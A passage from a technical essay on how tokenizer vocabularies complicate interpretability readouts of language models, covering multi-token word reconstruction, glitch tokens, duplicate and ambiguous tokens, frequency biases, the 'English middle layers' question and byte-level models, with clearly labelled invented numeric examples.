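Each term measures how much the probability that the probes give to the correct token falls between layers 1 and 9. "Self" is the last token's fall for itself. The other two terms cover the two tokens before each position in the sequence. One adds up the falls for tokens inside the sequence, and the other adds up the falls for tokens outside it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at "rolling" in "patrolling" the probability falls by 0.8 for "rolling" itself and by 0.9 for "pat", while the three outside falls are 0.1 each. The score is (0.8 + 0.9 − 0.3) / 5 = 0.28. Subtracting the outside falls penalises a sequence that cuts a longer word short.

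An algorithm then divides each document into the highest-scoring sequences that don't overlap. It recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b from 500 Wikipedia articles, and 44.9% of the sequences were multi-token words or named entities. It found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. On other text, one of the top sequences was a row of 72 equals signs.

For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names. Many of the others were longer expressions, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". Llama-3-8b's tokenizer has four times as many tokens as Llama-2-7b's, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that this shifted the model's implicit vocabulary towards larger units. There is no reference list of what a model treats as one unit, so it is hard to say which of these entries are errors.

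### The second layer of Llama 2

Later work traces detokenization to particular components. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split single-token words in two and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for the split and intact words at layer 30 of Llama2-7B. Some splits came much closer to the intact word than others. The similarity was 0.94 for "fo" + "lder" but 0.51 for "fo" + "od", and 0.91 for "po" + "or" but 0.48 for "err" + "or".

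Word pairs such as "poor" and "error" share their last fragment, so any difference at that position has to come from the earlier fragment. The researchers patched an activation from the successful word into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word.

| Patched output in Layer 1 | Words share the last fragment | Words share the first fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 53% of the gap | 1% |
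| Feed-forward | less than 28% | 53% |

Layer 1 is the second layer because numbering starts at zero. Attention brings in the first fragment, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last fragment. Three attention heads accounted for most of the attention effect.

When a word was split into six fragments instead of two, the model closed 80% of the gap by Layer 6 instead of Layer 2, and the fragments in between passed information along. All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested showed the same division of labour. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention the distance between tokens, took one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took five to ten.

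These layers are earlier than those at which Kaplan and colleagues could identify split words, because the two experiments measure different things. Patching shows when the vector contains enough information for later layers to produce the right word, while comparing the vector with W_E shows when it already resembles the word's embedding. Someone using a vocabulary readout can't identify the word until the vector resembles its embedding.

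Fragments that people can read don't necessarily help the model. When "advanced" was split into "advance" + "d", which looks like the sensible split, Llama2-7B predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". When the word was split into "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted "technology", much as it did after the intact word.

Busigin and Pinter studied only words that have their own token, so the model seldom receives these words in pieces. Their results can't show whether the same mechanism handles rare words and names, which tokenizers always split.

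In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) apply Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test to naturally split words, mainly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They find that models often build up a word in stages. For example, the tokenizer cuts "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model could repeat "Lay" from the vector at "ay" in the first layer, and the whole name from the vector at "la" in the fifth. They saw this in languages from English to Gujarati.

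Languages differ greatly in how much their words must be rebuilt from fragments. With Qwen3's tokenizer, Hindi takes more than four times as many tokens as English for the same content, and Odia takes about ten times as many. Most token positions in an Odia text therefore fall in the middle of a word, and few have a label that a reader of Odia would recognise.

### Madison Square Garden is located in

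A model may also represent a split word or phrase before writing it. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how many tokens ahead a single vector encodes in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts " New" and then " York". The researchers copied the vector at "in" into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model continued with the same tokens.

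This worked best with a prompt trained for each layer to bring the information out. With vectors from the middle layers, the model then predicted the token after next correctly about 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that uses only the preceding token.

The new prompt also received " New" before the model had to produce " York", so the moved vector doesn't account for the whole figure, which is why the baseline matters. Pal and colleagues also tested only cases where GPT-J-6B had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy depended heavily on the model's confidence in that token, rising from 26% when the token's probability was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%.

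*Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) supports the general finding. It observes that ordinary language models hold a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one, and trains them to output several at once. But that shows what a model can do with the information after extra training. The couplet is better evidence that a model uses such information, because swapping "fight" for "light" changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

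### Why so many answers are one token long

Wang and colleagues used only single-token names in their study of how a model predicts who got the drink, and this restriction is typical. According to *Query Circuits* (2025), all existing methods for finding circuits focus on single-token outputs, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option.

This is practical because a one-token answer has one logit, at one position, in one run of the model. One-token names in the prompt also keep every example the same length. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) notes that researchers can easily include positions in a circuit when all inputs share the same length and structure. If "Mary" takes one token and another name takes three, the second name no longer falls at the same position in every example.

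The evidence comes from common words, which need little detokenization, so a circuit for "Mary" may not carry over to a surname split into four tokens. Even small changes in form can change which circuit a model uses. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that phi-1.5, a small language model, used significantly different circuits for logical expressions with and without parentheses, even though the parentheses made no difference to the answer.

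### Marlow, Marsden and Anna

Suppose we want to study longer names anyway, using the prompt "When Marlow, Marsden and Anna went to the store, Marsden gave a drink to". Either Marlow or Anna would be a sensible answer. An imaginary tokenizer splits " Marlow" into " Mar" + "low" and " Marsden" into " Mar" + "sden", but keeps " Anna" as one token. The probabilities in this example are also invented.

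| Name | First token | Second token | Whole name | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Marsden | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Anna | 0.3 | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |

(The average is the geometric mean, which is what dividing the summed log-probability by the number of tokens amounts to.)

**First fragment only.** The simplest option is to treat " Mar" as the answer. Marlow and Marsden then share a row of W_U, so u_A − u_B is zero and every component scores exactly zero, even if the model distinguishes the two people. Comparing Marlow with Anna gives a misleading result, because " Mar" has a probability of 0.4 and " Anna" 0.3, although the model is more likely to write "Anna" than "Marlow". A head that raises " Mar" may also promote Marsden, the wrong answer.

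Summing the log-probabilities of a name's tokens gives the log-probability of the whole name, and ranks Anna first. But each extra token can only lower the total, so names split into many tokens tend to rank lower. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this and puts even Marsden ahead of Anna. Neither ranking is simply correct, and a researcher who tries both can pick whichever is more convenient.

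The sum also covers only one way of splitting the name into tokens. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) gives the example of "sampler", which a tokenizer might always split into "sam" + "pler", although "sa" + "mp" + "ler" and many other sequences produce the same text. The word's probability is the total over all these sequences, so the probability of a single split understates it.

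Patching works with a summed score, since it only needs a number to compare before and after. Direct logit attribution is harder, because the logarithm of a probability includes the softmax denominator, which doesn't divide neatly among components. For Marlow against Marsden the denominators cancel:

log P(Marlow) − log P(Marsden) = z_low − z_sden, measured after " Mar"

So this comparison reduces to an ordinary logit difference, taken one token later than usual. In the comparison of Marlow with Anna, however, the softmax denominator from the second step does not cancel.

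**Attribution at each fragment.** The third option is to run the analysis separately for " Mar" and for "low". This separates the two steps, but the two analyses measure different things. Once " Mar" is in the text, a head could raise "low" just because "low" followed " Mar" earlier in the prompt. Late neurons that spell out words, like the one that promotes "rag" after "st", would also receive attribution even though they played no part in choosing the person.

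The opposite error is possible too. If the model had already selected Marlow at the word "to", the components that selected it would affect "low" only indirectly, so direct attribution at " Mar" would miss them. *Query Circuits* says no existing study has fully solved the problem of attributing an output across several runs of the model.

### Finding the right layer and position

One defense of readable tokens is that the fragments are only a temporary inconvenience. If the model rebuilds most words within a few layers, a researcher can recover whole words, including many that the vocabulary lacks, by looking at the last fragment in a deep enough layer. The results on Llama2-7B largely support this for English input text.

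Splitting words into fragments makes the method less automatic. The right layer depends on the model and the length of the word. The right position is usually the last fragment, but context can make the word readable earlier. The standard readout through W_U is unsuited to reading the current word, and the alternatives either cover only words that have their own token or require running the model again. A word the model is about to write doesn't have a last fragment to read yet.

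Some of this searching could be automated. Busigin and Pinter found a single direction in Llama2-7B's Layer 2 that distinguishes well-rebuilt words from badly rebuilt ones. In ordinary sentences, a successful case scored higher than a failed one 97% of the time, though they left out the middle 60% of cases. If the direction also works for words that tokenizers always split, a display could use it to mark the positions where its word labels are unreliable.

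Another possibility is to add rows for the missing words. Kaplan and colleagues converted Llama2-7B's internal vectors for multi-token words into new rows of W_E and W_U, and trained only a small adjustment to those rows. The model's accuracy on all tokens of Wikipedia text barely changed, from 52.2% to 51.9%. When an added word came next, the modified model ranked its new token first 17.1% of the time, while the original model ranked the word's first fragment first 32.2% of the time. In Arabic the figures were 40.2% and 41.3%. Kaplan and colleagues added the rows to shorten the input, but a vocabulary readout could use them to list whole words.

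## Which quirks of a vocabulary mislead the interpreter?

Adding rows for missing words would not fix other problems. A token that spells a whole, familiar word can still mislead the interpreter if its vector is almost untrained, if other tokens spell the same word, if the token is common enough to score high on any input, or if the word has two meanings.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported a set of tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp". Many of them made GPT-3 give varying answers at temperature 0, where the program always picks the top-scoring token and so should produce the same text every time.

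The quirks that mislead the interpreter are glitch tokens, which are in the vocabulary but rarely or never appeared in the model's training text. They exist because developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, often with different text. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate results of its merges, so GPT-2's vocabulary includes " TheNitrome", a step toward the username " TheNitromeFan". In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens of the coding model StarCoder2 to a single document, which repeats a run-together string of Latin filler to show how long a variable name can be in Java.

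Training affects a token's two vectors differently. Its row of W_E changes only when the token appears in the input. The row of an unseen token therefore keeps its small starting values, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay. Its row of W_U changes at every step, because the softmax involves every token. In plain gradient descent, if token t is never the right answer, each prediction moves its row as follows:

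u_t ← u_t − η p_t norm(h_final)

Here η is the step size and p_t is the probability the model gave to t. Each unseen token's row moves away from the model's typical final vector, so these rows come to point in roughly the same direction.

Land and Bartolo use both effects to find suspicious tokens. If a model has separate input and output tables, they rank its tokens by the length of their rows in W_E, shortest first. If it uses one table for both, they average the rows of tokens they know are unused and look for other rows that point the same way. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the 2% most suspicious tokens, and count a token as confirmed if the model always gives it a probability below 1%.

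| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Llama2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

Apart from vocabulary size, the main cause of glitch tokens seems to be training the tokenizer and the model on different text. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were trained on the same dataset, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo v1.7 uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer but was trained on other data, and 175 failed. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's tokenizer and has about three times as many confirmed glitch tokens as GPT-2 XL, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", which Land and Bartolo did not confirm in GPT-2 itself.

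The shortlist works well for OLMo, where testing the whole vocabulary raised the count only from 175 to 191. It may be too short for Qwen1.5, since 83% of the tokens on it failed.

Glitch tokens can also give a vocabulary readout a false theme. Their rows are similar, so a vector that points away from the typical final vector scores high for many of them at once. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that glitch tokens tend to cluster in the embedding space. Under-training may explain Miyashita's group of Gemma-2 2B tokens with the long s, which looked like a sign that the model had trained on old books. Land and Bartolo found many tokens with that letter among the under-trained ones in the first Gemma models. If the rows are alike because they received so little training, the group is better evidence of old books in the tokenizer's data than in the model's.

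Checking a readout's top tokens against a list of under-trained tokens requires only the model's weights and a few prompts, so interpreters have little reason to skip it.

### Glitch tokens in newer models

The newer OpenAI models have such tokens too. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used the published weights of gpt-oss to look for strange tokens in the vocabulary it shares with GPT-5. When he asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The token's vector seems to carry some of the word's meaning but not enough to identify the string.

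Many of the other strange tokens are phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. Some have unusually long rows in W_E, although weight decay should have made the rows of unused tokens short. A commenter on the post objected that row length depends on many factors, and that the weight decay argument relies on training details OpenAI may not have published. Row length is useful for choosing which tokens to test, but it doesn't establish whether a model has learned a token.

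Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested every token of ten open models by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of each vocabulary failed at least one task. Land and Bartolo typically found 0.1–1%, but this doesn't mean that glitch tokens have become more common, because the new definition is much broader. The counts for Qwen3.8-27B, which has 248,320 tokens, show how much the definition matters:

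| Definition of a glitch token | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Fails repetition | 16,884 | 6.8% |
| Fails repetition or spelling | 23,706 | 9.5% |
| Fails repetition, spelling or counting | 29,451 | 11.9% |

A model receives a token's number and not its letters, so it can have learned what a word means and still miscount its characters. Tang and colleagues reply that most tokens pass the counting task, so a failure is evidence about the particular token. That may be true, but the failure need not show that the model hasn't learned the token's meaning. Of the three tests, the repetition test is the most relevant to someone reading vocabulary lists.

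Tang and colleagues also cite Claude Opus 5 as a current model with the problem. Their source, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), reports that the prompt "see the below" followed by a dash produces unrelated text. Hruss thinks Claude is treating the prompt as unfinished and continuing it. If so, the case has nothing to do with under-trained tokens. For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a user's bug report about endless repetition, which could have many causes.

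Repairing glitch tokens is more useful to an interpreter than counting them. When asked about "fortawesome", one model described a fort-building game, but it correctly described an icon library when a space separated "fort" from "awesome". GlitchPatch keeps the text unchanged and replaces the glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string. It searches for the best replacement for each token and fixes 85.1% of the failures on average. Undoing the token's last merge fixed only 38–44% in three models.

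The repair also reduced the models' loss on the 32 tokens after a glitch token by 3.8%, so a poor vector at one position makes the following text harder to predict. If a readout makes no sense, a researcher could split the string differently and read it again. Tang and colleagues measured the models' behaviour, not their readouts, but a string the model handles better is probably easier to read too.

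### One word, many rows

Many words have the opposite problem of too many tokens. GPT-4 has unrelated entries for " world" and "World", and a multilingual vocabulary adds translations. A concept's score is then spread over several rows, as in this invented readout where only five tokens have a noticeable probability:

| Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| " the" | 5.0 | 46.8% |
| " spider" | 4.0 | 17.2% |
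| "spider" | 3.8 | 14.1% |
| " Spider" | 3.6 | 11.5% |
| " araña" (Spanish) | 3.5 | 10.4% |

The sorted list puts " the" far ahead, but the four spider tokens together have 53.2%. Duplicates can also exaggerate a concept. If the top ten tokens are all forms of "spider", a top-ten list omits "legs", even if "legs" scores nearly as high.

The obvious correction is to add the probabilities, which in terms of logits means:

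score of a group = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The spider group scores 5.13, just above " the". *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses the same sum for much larger groups. It compares all tokens that begin with a Latin letter with all those that begin with a letter from another script, such as Devanagari, which is used for Hindi.

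This formula favors larger groups. If all logits were equal, a word with eight spellings would score higher than a word with one by log 8, or about 2.1. Gurgurov and colleagues cancel this bias by measuring how the difference between the groups changes when they patch part of the model.

The interpreter also has to decide what belongs in a group. It isn't obvious whether "spiders" or "arachnid" should count, and the choice can matter a lot, as it did for the word lists in the study of evaluation awareness.

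Duplicates also complicate tests of behaviour. When Land and Bartolo asked models to repeat a token with a leading space, the models often answered with the same word without the space. They varied their prompts to allow for this, because otherwise a well-known word could look like a glitch token.

### A head start for common words

Some tokens score high whatever the vector contains. In GPT-2 this comes partly from the final normalization, which differs from the one in gpt-oss. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and adds a trained vector β at the end:

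norm(h) = g × (h − mean) / sd + β

Multiplying by W_U gives two parts:

z = W_U (g × (h − mean) / sd) + W_U β

The second part doesn't depend on h, so the logit lens adds it to every readout at every layer. Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that β in GPT-2 encodes how frequent words are in the training text. An invented example shows what removing it can do:

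| Token | From the vector | From β | Full readout | Readout without β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " the" | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| " spider" | 3.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| " web" | 2.4 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

With β the list starts with " the", and without it " the" comes last.

Whether to remove β depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know what the model would output at this point should keep it, because the model adds β before making its prediction. A researcher who wants to know what the vector represents should remove it. In direct logit attribution, β should be listed as a separate term. Comparing two tokens' logits cancels its contribution only if β adds the same amount to both.

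The formula for gpt-oss has no β, but common words can still have an advantage in that model, for example through neurons that raise or lower logits according to frequency. Subtracting each token's average score over many unrelated texts is a correction that works for any model. It can go too far, since it also removes anything those texts really have in common.

### Which bank?

The token " bank" has one row in W_U for both the financial meaning and the river meaning. If it tops a readout, the reader still doesn't know which meaning the model is representing, or whether the model has resolved the ambiguity.

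Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed such words through three models. They wrote pairs of sentences that use a word in different senses, such as a "mouse" that a cat chases and a "wireless mouse". At each layer they measured the cosine distance between the word's two vectors. These are the typical distances for words with unrelated meanings (means for GPT-2, medians for the others):

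| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The vectors moved apart and then partly back together, but their logit-lens next-token predictions kept diverging up to the last layers. Two fairly similar vectors can therefore lead to very different predictions, because W_U can turn a small difference in direction into a large difference in logits. A researcher who concludes from cosine similarity that the model has merged two senses could be wrong.

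It is less clear that the distances measure meaning. In one of the example sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank". In these models, a word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it, so the vector at "bank" can't yet represent a riverbank, and its distance from the "bank" in another sentence has to come from the different openings. For comparison, the researchers measured words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller distances. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, whereas the sentences for the two senses mostly don't. A better comparison would use one word in the same sense in two unrelated sentences.

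The researchers also swapped vectors between sentences. When they swapped late-layer vectors, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the vector came from, compared with 23–34% for early-layer vectors. They take this as evidence that the late vectors still carry the distinction. That is surely right, but it would be hard to get any other result, since a late swap leaves few layers that could change the prediction.

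The other tokens in the list are often the best clue to a word's meaning. The tokens " river" and " mud" near " bank" suggest the side of a river, while " loan" suggests the financial institution. A better test is to replace one of those neighbours and see whether the answer changes.

### When the split changes

A tokenizer normally splits a string in only one way, but the model can process other splits of the same text. Tang and colleagues mention earlier studies in which some models tolerated unusual splits or even benefited from them, but their own experiments show that this tolerance has limits.

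The first attempt to repair glitch tokens deleted the merge rules that create them. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token but also a step in building the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule, "Infrastructure" became three tokens, and the model failed at least one of the three tasks on it. Deleting the rules for all glitch tokens caused failures on 6.5% of Qwen's normal tokens and 9.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Many normal tokens kept their usual form, so the failure rate among those that changed must be higher.

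Splitting a token into smaller pieces isn't always safer. Breaking glitch tokens into individual characters or bytes fixed only 48–54% of them in three models, far fewer than choosing a split for each token. This is another reason to be cautious about experiments like Busigin and Pinter's, which cut common words into artificial fragments.

### The probability of a word

Psycholinguists often compare how long people look at a word with the word's surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability a language model gives it. Calculating that probability from the word's tokens gives a slightly wrong value, even when the word is a single token and can't be split any other way.

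When a tokenizer attaches each space to the token that follows it, a token that looks like a whole word may be only the start of a longer one. Suppose a tokenizer has the token " can" but splits " canopy" into " can" and "opy". The probability of " can" after "They bought a" then covers both "can" and "canopy". Only the next token shows whether the word has ended, whereas a person reading the page sees the space after "can" immediately.

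To get the probability of the whole word, we need the probability B that the next token starts something new, such as a space, a punctuation mark or the end of the text:

P(word) = P(its tokens) × B(after the word) / B(before the word)

We divide by the probability of a boundary before the word because we already know that the previous word has ended. With invented values of 0.10 for " can", 0.70 for a boundary after it and 0.95 for a boundary before it, the word's probability is about 0.074. Its surprisal is therefore 3.8 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for the token alone. The error from using the token's surprisal as the word's is largest for words that also begin many other words.

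Attribution has the same problem here as with Marlow and Marsden, since a component that raises the logit of " can" may be promoting either word.

Comparing models with different vocabularies adds another difficulty. People often complain that the average loss per token is useless for this, because tokens differ in length. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, agree with the complaint but show that the usual remedy, measuring bits per byte of text, doesn't make the comparison neutral either. For an untrained model that gives all V tokens the same probability:

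bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary reduces the first factor and increases the second. On English web text, their product is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, so some tokenizers score better than others before the models are trained.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also separate the part of a score that depends on which answer a model chooses from the part that depends on which of several equivalent ways it writes that answer. They prove that a score must include the second part if only the true distribution over exact strings can get the best score. A vocabulary readout similarly mixes the choice of answer with the choice of spelling. An interpreter should combine the spellings of "spider" to find out whether a model has identified one, but keep them separate to study how it will write the word.

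### Does the model work in English?

All these quirks affect how to interpret one of the best-known findings from vocabulary readouts. Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that when a model processes another language, its middle layers seem to pass through English. One reading is that the model translates its input into English, processes it in English, and translates the result back. The other is that the middle layers hold a concept that belongs to no language, and the readout ranks English words highest because of the vocabulary.

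To see that the second reading is possible, suppose the first coordinate of a vector represents the concept of a flower, and the second is positive for English and negative for French. The row of W_U for " flower" is (3, 1) and the row for " fleur" is (2.5, −1).

| Vector | " flower" | " fleur" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a flower in no particular language | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| (1, −1), a flower in French | 2.0 | 3.5 |

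The first vector contains no English, yet the readout ranks " flower" first because that token's row is slightly longer in the direction of the concept. English could easily have this advantage in real models, which are usually trained on far more English than French.

Some later evidence fits this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues' feature for numerical limits promoted forms of "limit" in several languages. Karne (2026), whom Gurgurov and colleagues cite, found that the same sentence in different scripts activates largely the same sparse autoencoder features. But neither result is decisive, because a model that translated everything into English would also produce considerable overlap.

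According to Gurgurov and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that the middle layers of Japanese models alternate between English and Japanese, depending on the target language. This suggests that the intermediate language needn't be English, though it could still be whichever language dominated a model's training.

Romanized words can also mislead an interpreter, because they spell another language in the Latin letters that English uses. Saji and colleagues (2025) found them in the middle layers of models that were translating to or from languages with non-Latin scripts. Gurgurov and colleagues then looked at transliteration, where the model only has to change the script. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the logit lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va", pieces of the romanized word "kaduva", between layers 20 and 40. Transliteration doesn't require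 the meaning of a word, so we can infer little about translation from the absence of "tiger".

The vocabulary also affects which pieces can appear in a readout. The researchers chose Llama-2-13B for this example because it has whole tokens for Devanagari characters. Llama 3 splits those characters into bytes, which a readout can't display as letters, so Latin fragments are easier to notice in Llama 3. Gurgurov and colleagues counted only romanized tokens across models, and found them in the upper layers for all five target scripts.

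Their interventions are better evidence that a model handles content and script separately. They averaged a model's activations on Hindi sentences in Devanagari and in Latin script, then added the difference between the two averages at every layer. When asked a question in Devanagari about time management, Llama-3.1-8B then answered in Hindi written in Latin letters rather than in English, and the meaning mostly survived. Averaging the Hindi difference with the one for Arabic gave a direction that also moved languages such as Russian and Greek into Latin script. The reverse direction was less predictable, and sometimes moved Polish into Cyrillic and French into Arabic script.

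In the same model, Gurgurov and colleagues also replaced the outputs of five late attention heads with those from Devanagari prompts. When they did this throughout the answer, the model switched from Latin script to Devanagari every time. No small group of heads had a comparable effect in the other direction. They conclude that Latin script is a kind of default, and that specific late components switch the output to other scripts.

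This suggests that at least some tasks don't require a full translation into English, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The experiments change the script of the output, and a model could set the script in its late layers whether its middle layers use English or shared concepts. Removing the English or romanized directions from the middle layers would help show whether the answer in the target language depends on them.

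Ambiguous words could provide another test. The German "Ufer" means the bank of a river, which is "orilla" in Spanish, while a bank for money is "banco". If a model works with the English word "bank", it should sometimes translate "Ufer" as "banco". That mistake should be rare if the model works with a shared concept, even when " bank" is the top token in the middle layers.

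## What becomes of these methods when a model reads and writes bytes?

A byte-level model avoids many of the quirks of a vocabulary because it doesn't have one. It reads and writes the bytes in which computers store text, choosing among 256 values instead of 200,000 tokens. People sometimes call such models tokenizer-free, but in *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) consider it more accurate to say that the tokenizer is UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text as bytes. Most interpretability methods still run on these models but return single bytes as labels.

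### Four designs

The simplest byte-level model is an ordinary transformer with a very small embedding table. Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models*, trained one with 40 layers and 836 million parameters, of which only 66,000 were in the byte vectors. Its main drawback is that the same text takes up about four times as many positions, because a subword token typically covers about four bytes.

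Other designs reduce the cost by grouping bytes into patches. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) has three parts, as *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) describes. A small local encoder turns the bytes into patch vectors, a large global transformer processes the patches, and a small local decoder predicts the bytes. A separate small byte model decides where patches begin. *KazByte* (2026) gives the rule:

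Hᵢ = −(sum over all 256 values v of p(v) log p(v)), and a new patch starts at byte i if Hᵢ > θ

Here p(v) is the small model's probability that byte i has the value v, and θ is a fixed threshold. Uncertainty tends to be high at the start of a word and low near the end. For example, almost nothing but "e" can follow " Pragu". Patches therefore often resemble words or large parts of words, but BLT can split the same word differently in different contexts.

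H-Net learns its patch boundaries during training. It compares the vectors of neighbouring bytes and starts a new patch where they point in sufficiently different directions. *The Right Byte First* (2026) reports that two other designs, AU-Net and HAT, use rules to split the text at word boundaries. Splitting at words probably makes their patches the easiest to label.

Minixhofer and colleagues made Bolmo by converting Olmo 3 7B, an open subword model, into a byte-level model. They kept Olmo's transformer layers as the global model and added new byte-level parts around them. First they froze the old layers and trained the new parts to imitate Olmo's tokenizer and predictions, then they trained everything together. BLT and H-Net place each boundary without seeing the next byte, so after "flower" they can't distinguish "flowers" from "flowerbed". Bolmo uses the next byte to place boundaries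 while reading a prompt. It can't do this while writing, so its output layer has two versions of every byte, one of which also ends the patch.

| Design | What most layers process | Output scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain byte transformer | single bytes | 256 |
| BLT | patches that start where the next byte is hard to predict | 256, after a local decoder |
| H-Net | patches with learned boundaries | 256, after a local decoder |
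| Bolmo | patches that mostly match Olmo 3's tokens | 512, after a local decoder |

The last three designs have no fixed table of possible patches, so their global layers are a little like a vision transformer. But a patch is still a piece of text, and a researcher can print it next to its position. The harm to attribution is greater, because the global layers' output has to pass through the local decoder before it affects a logit.

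### How good are byte models?

None of these designs has replaced subword models. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art models rely almost exclusively on subwords, and that byte models consistently struggle to match their training efficiency and performance. The byte models in use are mostly research models with public weights. Minixhofer and colleagues compared several of about the same size:

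| Average score | Bolmo 7B | BLT 7B | TFree-Hat 7B | EvaByte 6.5B | Olmo 3 7B (subword) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters | 75.1 | 49.3 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 56.0 |
| Code | 40.7 | 31.6 | 36.9 | 31.2 | 39.5 |
| Mathematics | 48.9 | 15.7 | 35.8 | 27.0 | 55.3 |
| Science questions | 65.5 | 49.0 | 62.1 | 54.0 | 66.3 |

H-Net has no model of this size. On a separate set of tests for models with about a billion parameters, the better version of H-Net scored 53.2, compared with 58.2 for Bolmo and 58.3 for the subword model from which Bolmo 1B was converted. Some of Bolmo's lead in spelling comes from its training data, which included synthetic spelling exercises.

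Conversion also works without patches. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (*One Byte, One Token*, 2026) turned Qwen3.8-27B into a plain byte model. Its vocabulary already contained a token for each of the 256 bytes, so they kept those tokens and some special symbols, deleted the rest, and continued training. The byte model's scores were statistically indistinguishable from the original's on two sets of mathematics and coding problems and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. It scored between four and five points lower on a Chinese exam and produced Chinese text at about a quarter of the original's speed. These results come from single runs by the model's developers, who haven't released the weights.

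For an interpreter, this means that the models people most want to understand still have readable vocabularies. That could change if conversion becomes cheap.

### Prague or Paris?

Direct logit attribution works on a plain byte transformer the same way it does on a token model, because the final vector is still a sum of contributions from the components and W_U still has one row per output. Each byte's logit therefore splits into one term per component, but a single byte is rarely a complete answer.

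Suppose a prompt ends with "The capital is" and the model might continue with "Prague" or "Paris". The first byte of either answer is a space and the second is "P". At both steps the two answers share a row of W_U, so every component contributes zero to the difference between their logits. The names "Marlow" and "Marsden" had the same problem in a subword model, but only because the imaginary tokenizer happened to give them the same first fragment. In a byte model, any two words that follow a space share at least the space byte.

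The answers separate at the third byte, where the shared terms have cancelled:

log P(Prague) − log P(Paris) = (z_r − z_a) + log P("ague" after " Pr") − log P("ris" after " Pa")

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit for "r" is 1.1 higher than the logit for "a", which makes "r" three times as likely. If the model then completes "Prague" with probability 0.8 and "Paris" with probability 0.9, "Prague" is about 2.7 times as likely overall. Nearly all of the choice between the two cities is made at one byte, and attribution can divide the logit difference at that byte exactly.

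Attribution at a single byte still measures something narrower than what the researcher wanted to know. A head that raises "r" after " P" also makes "Pretoria" and "Pristina" more likely. "Vienna" and "Vientiane" don't differ until the byte after " Vien". As with the second half of "Marlow", attribution that late can credit components that only complete a spelling and miss those that determined the city.

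Some questions avoid all this because the answer is one byte long. The spider's "8" and the ant's "6" are single bytes, as are the letters of multiple-choice options. The researchers who studied the drink sentences used single-token names to keep their examples aligned, but in a byte model "Mary" takes four positions and "Elizabeth" takes nine.

### Letters in place of words

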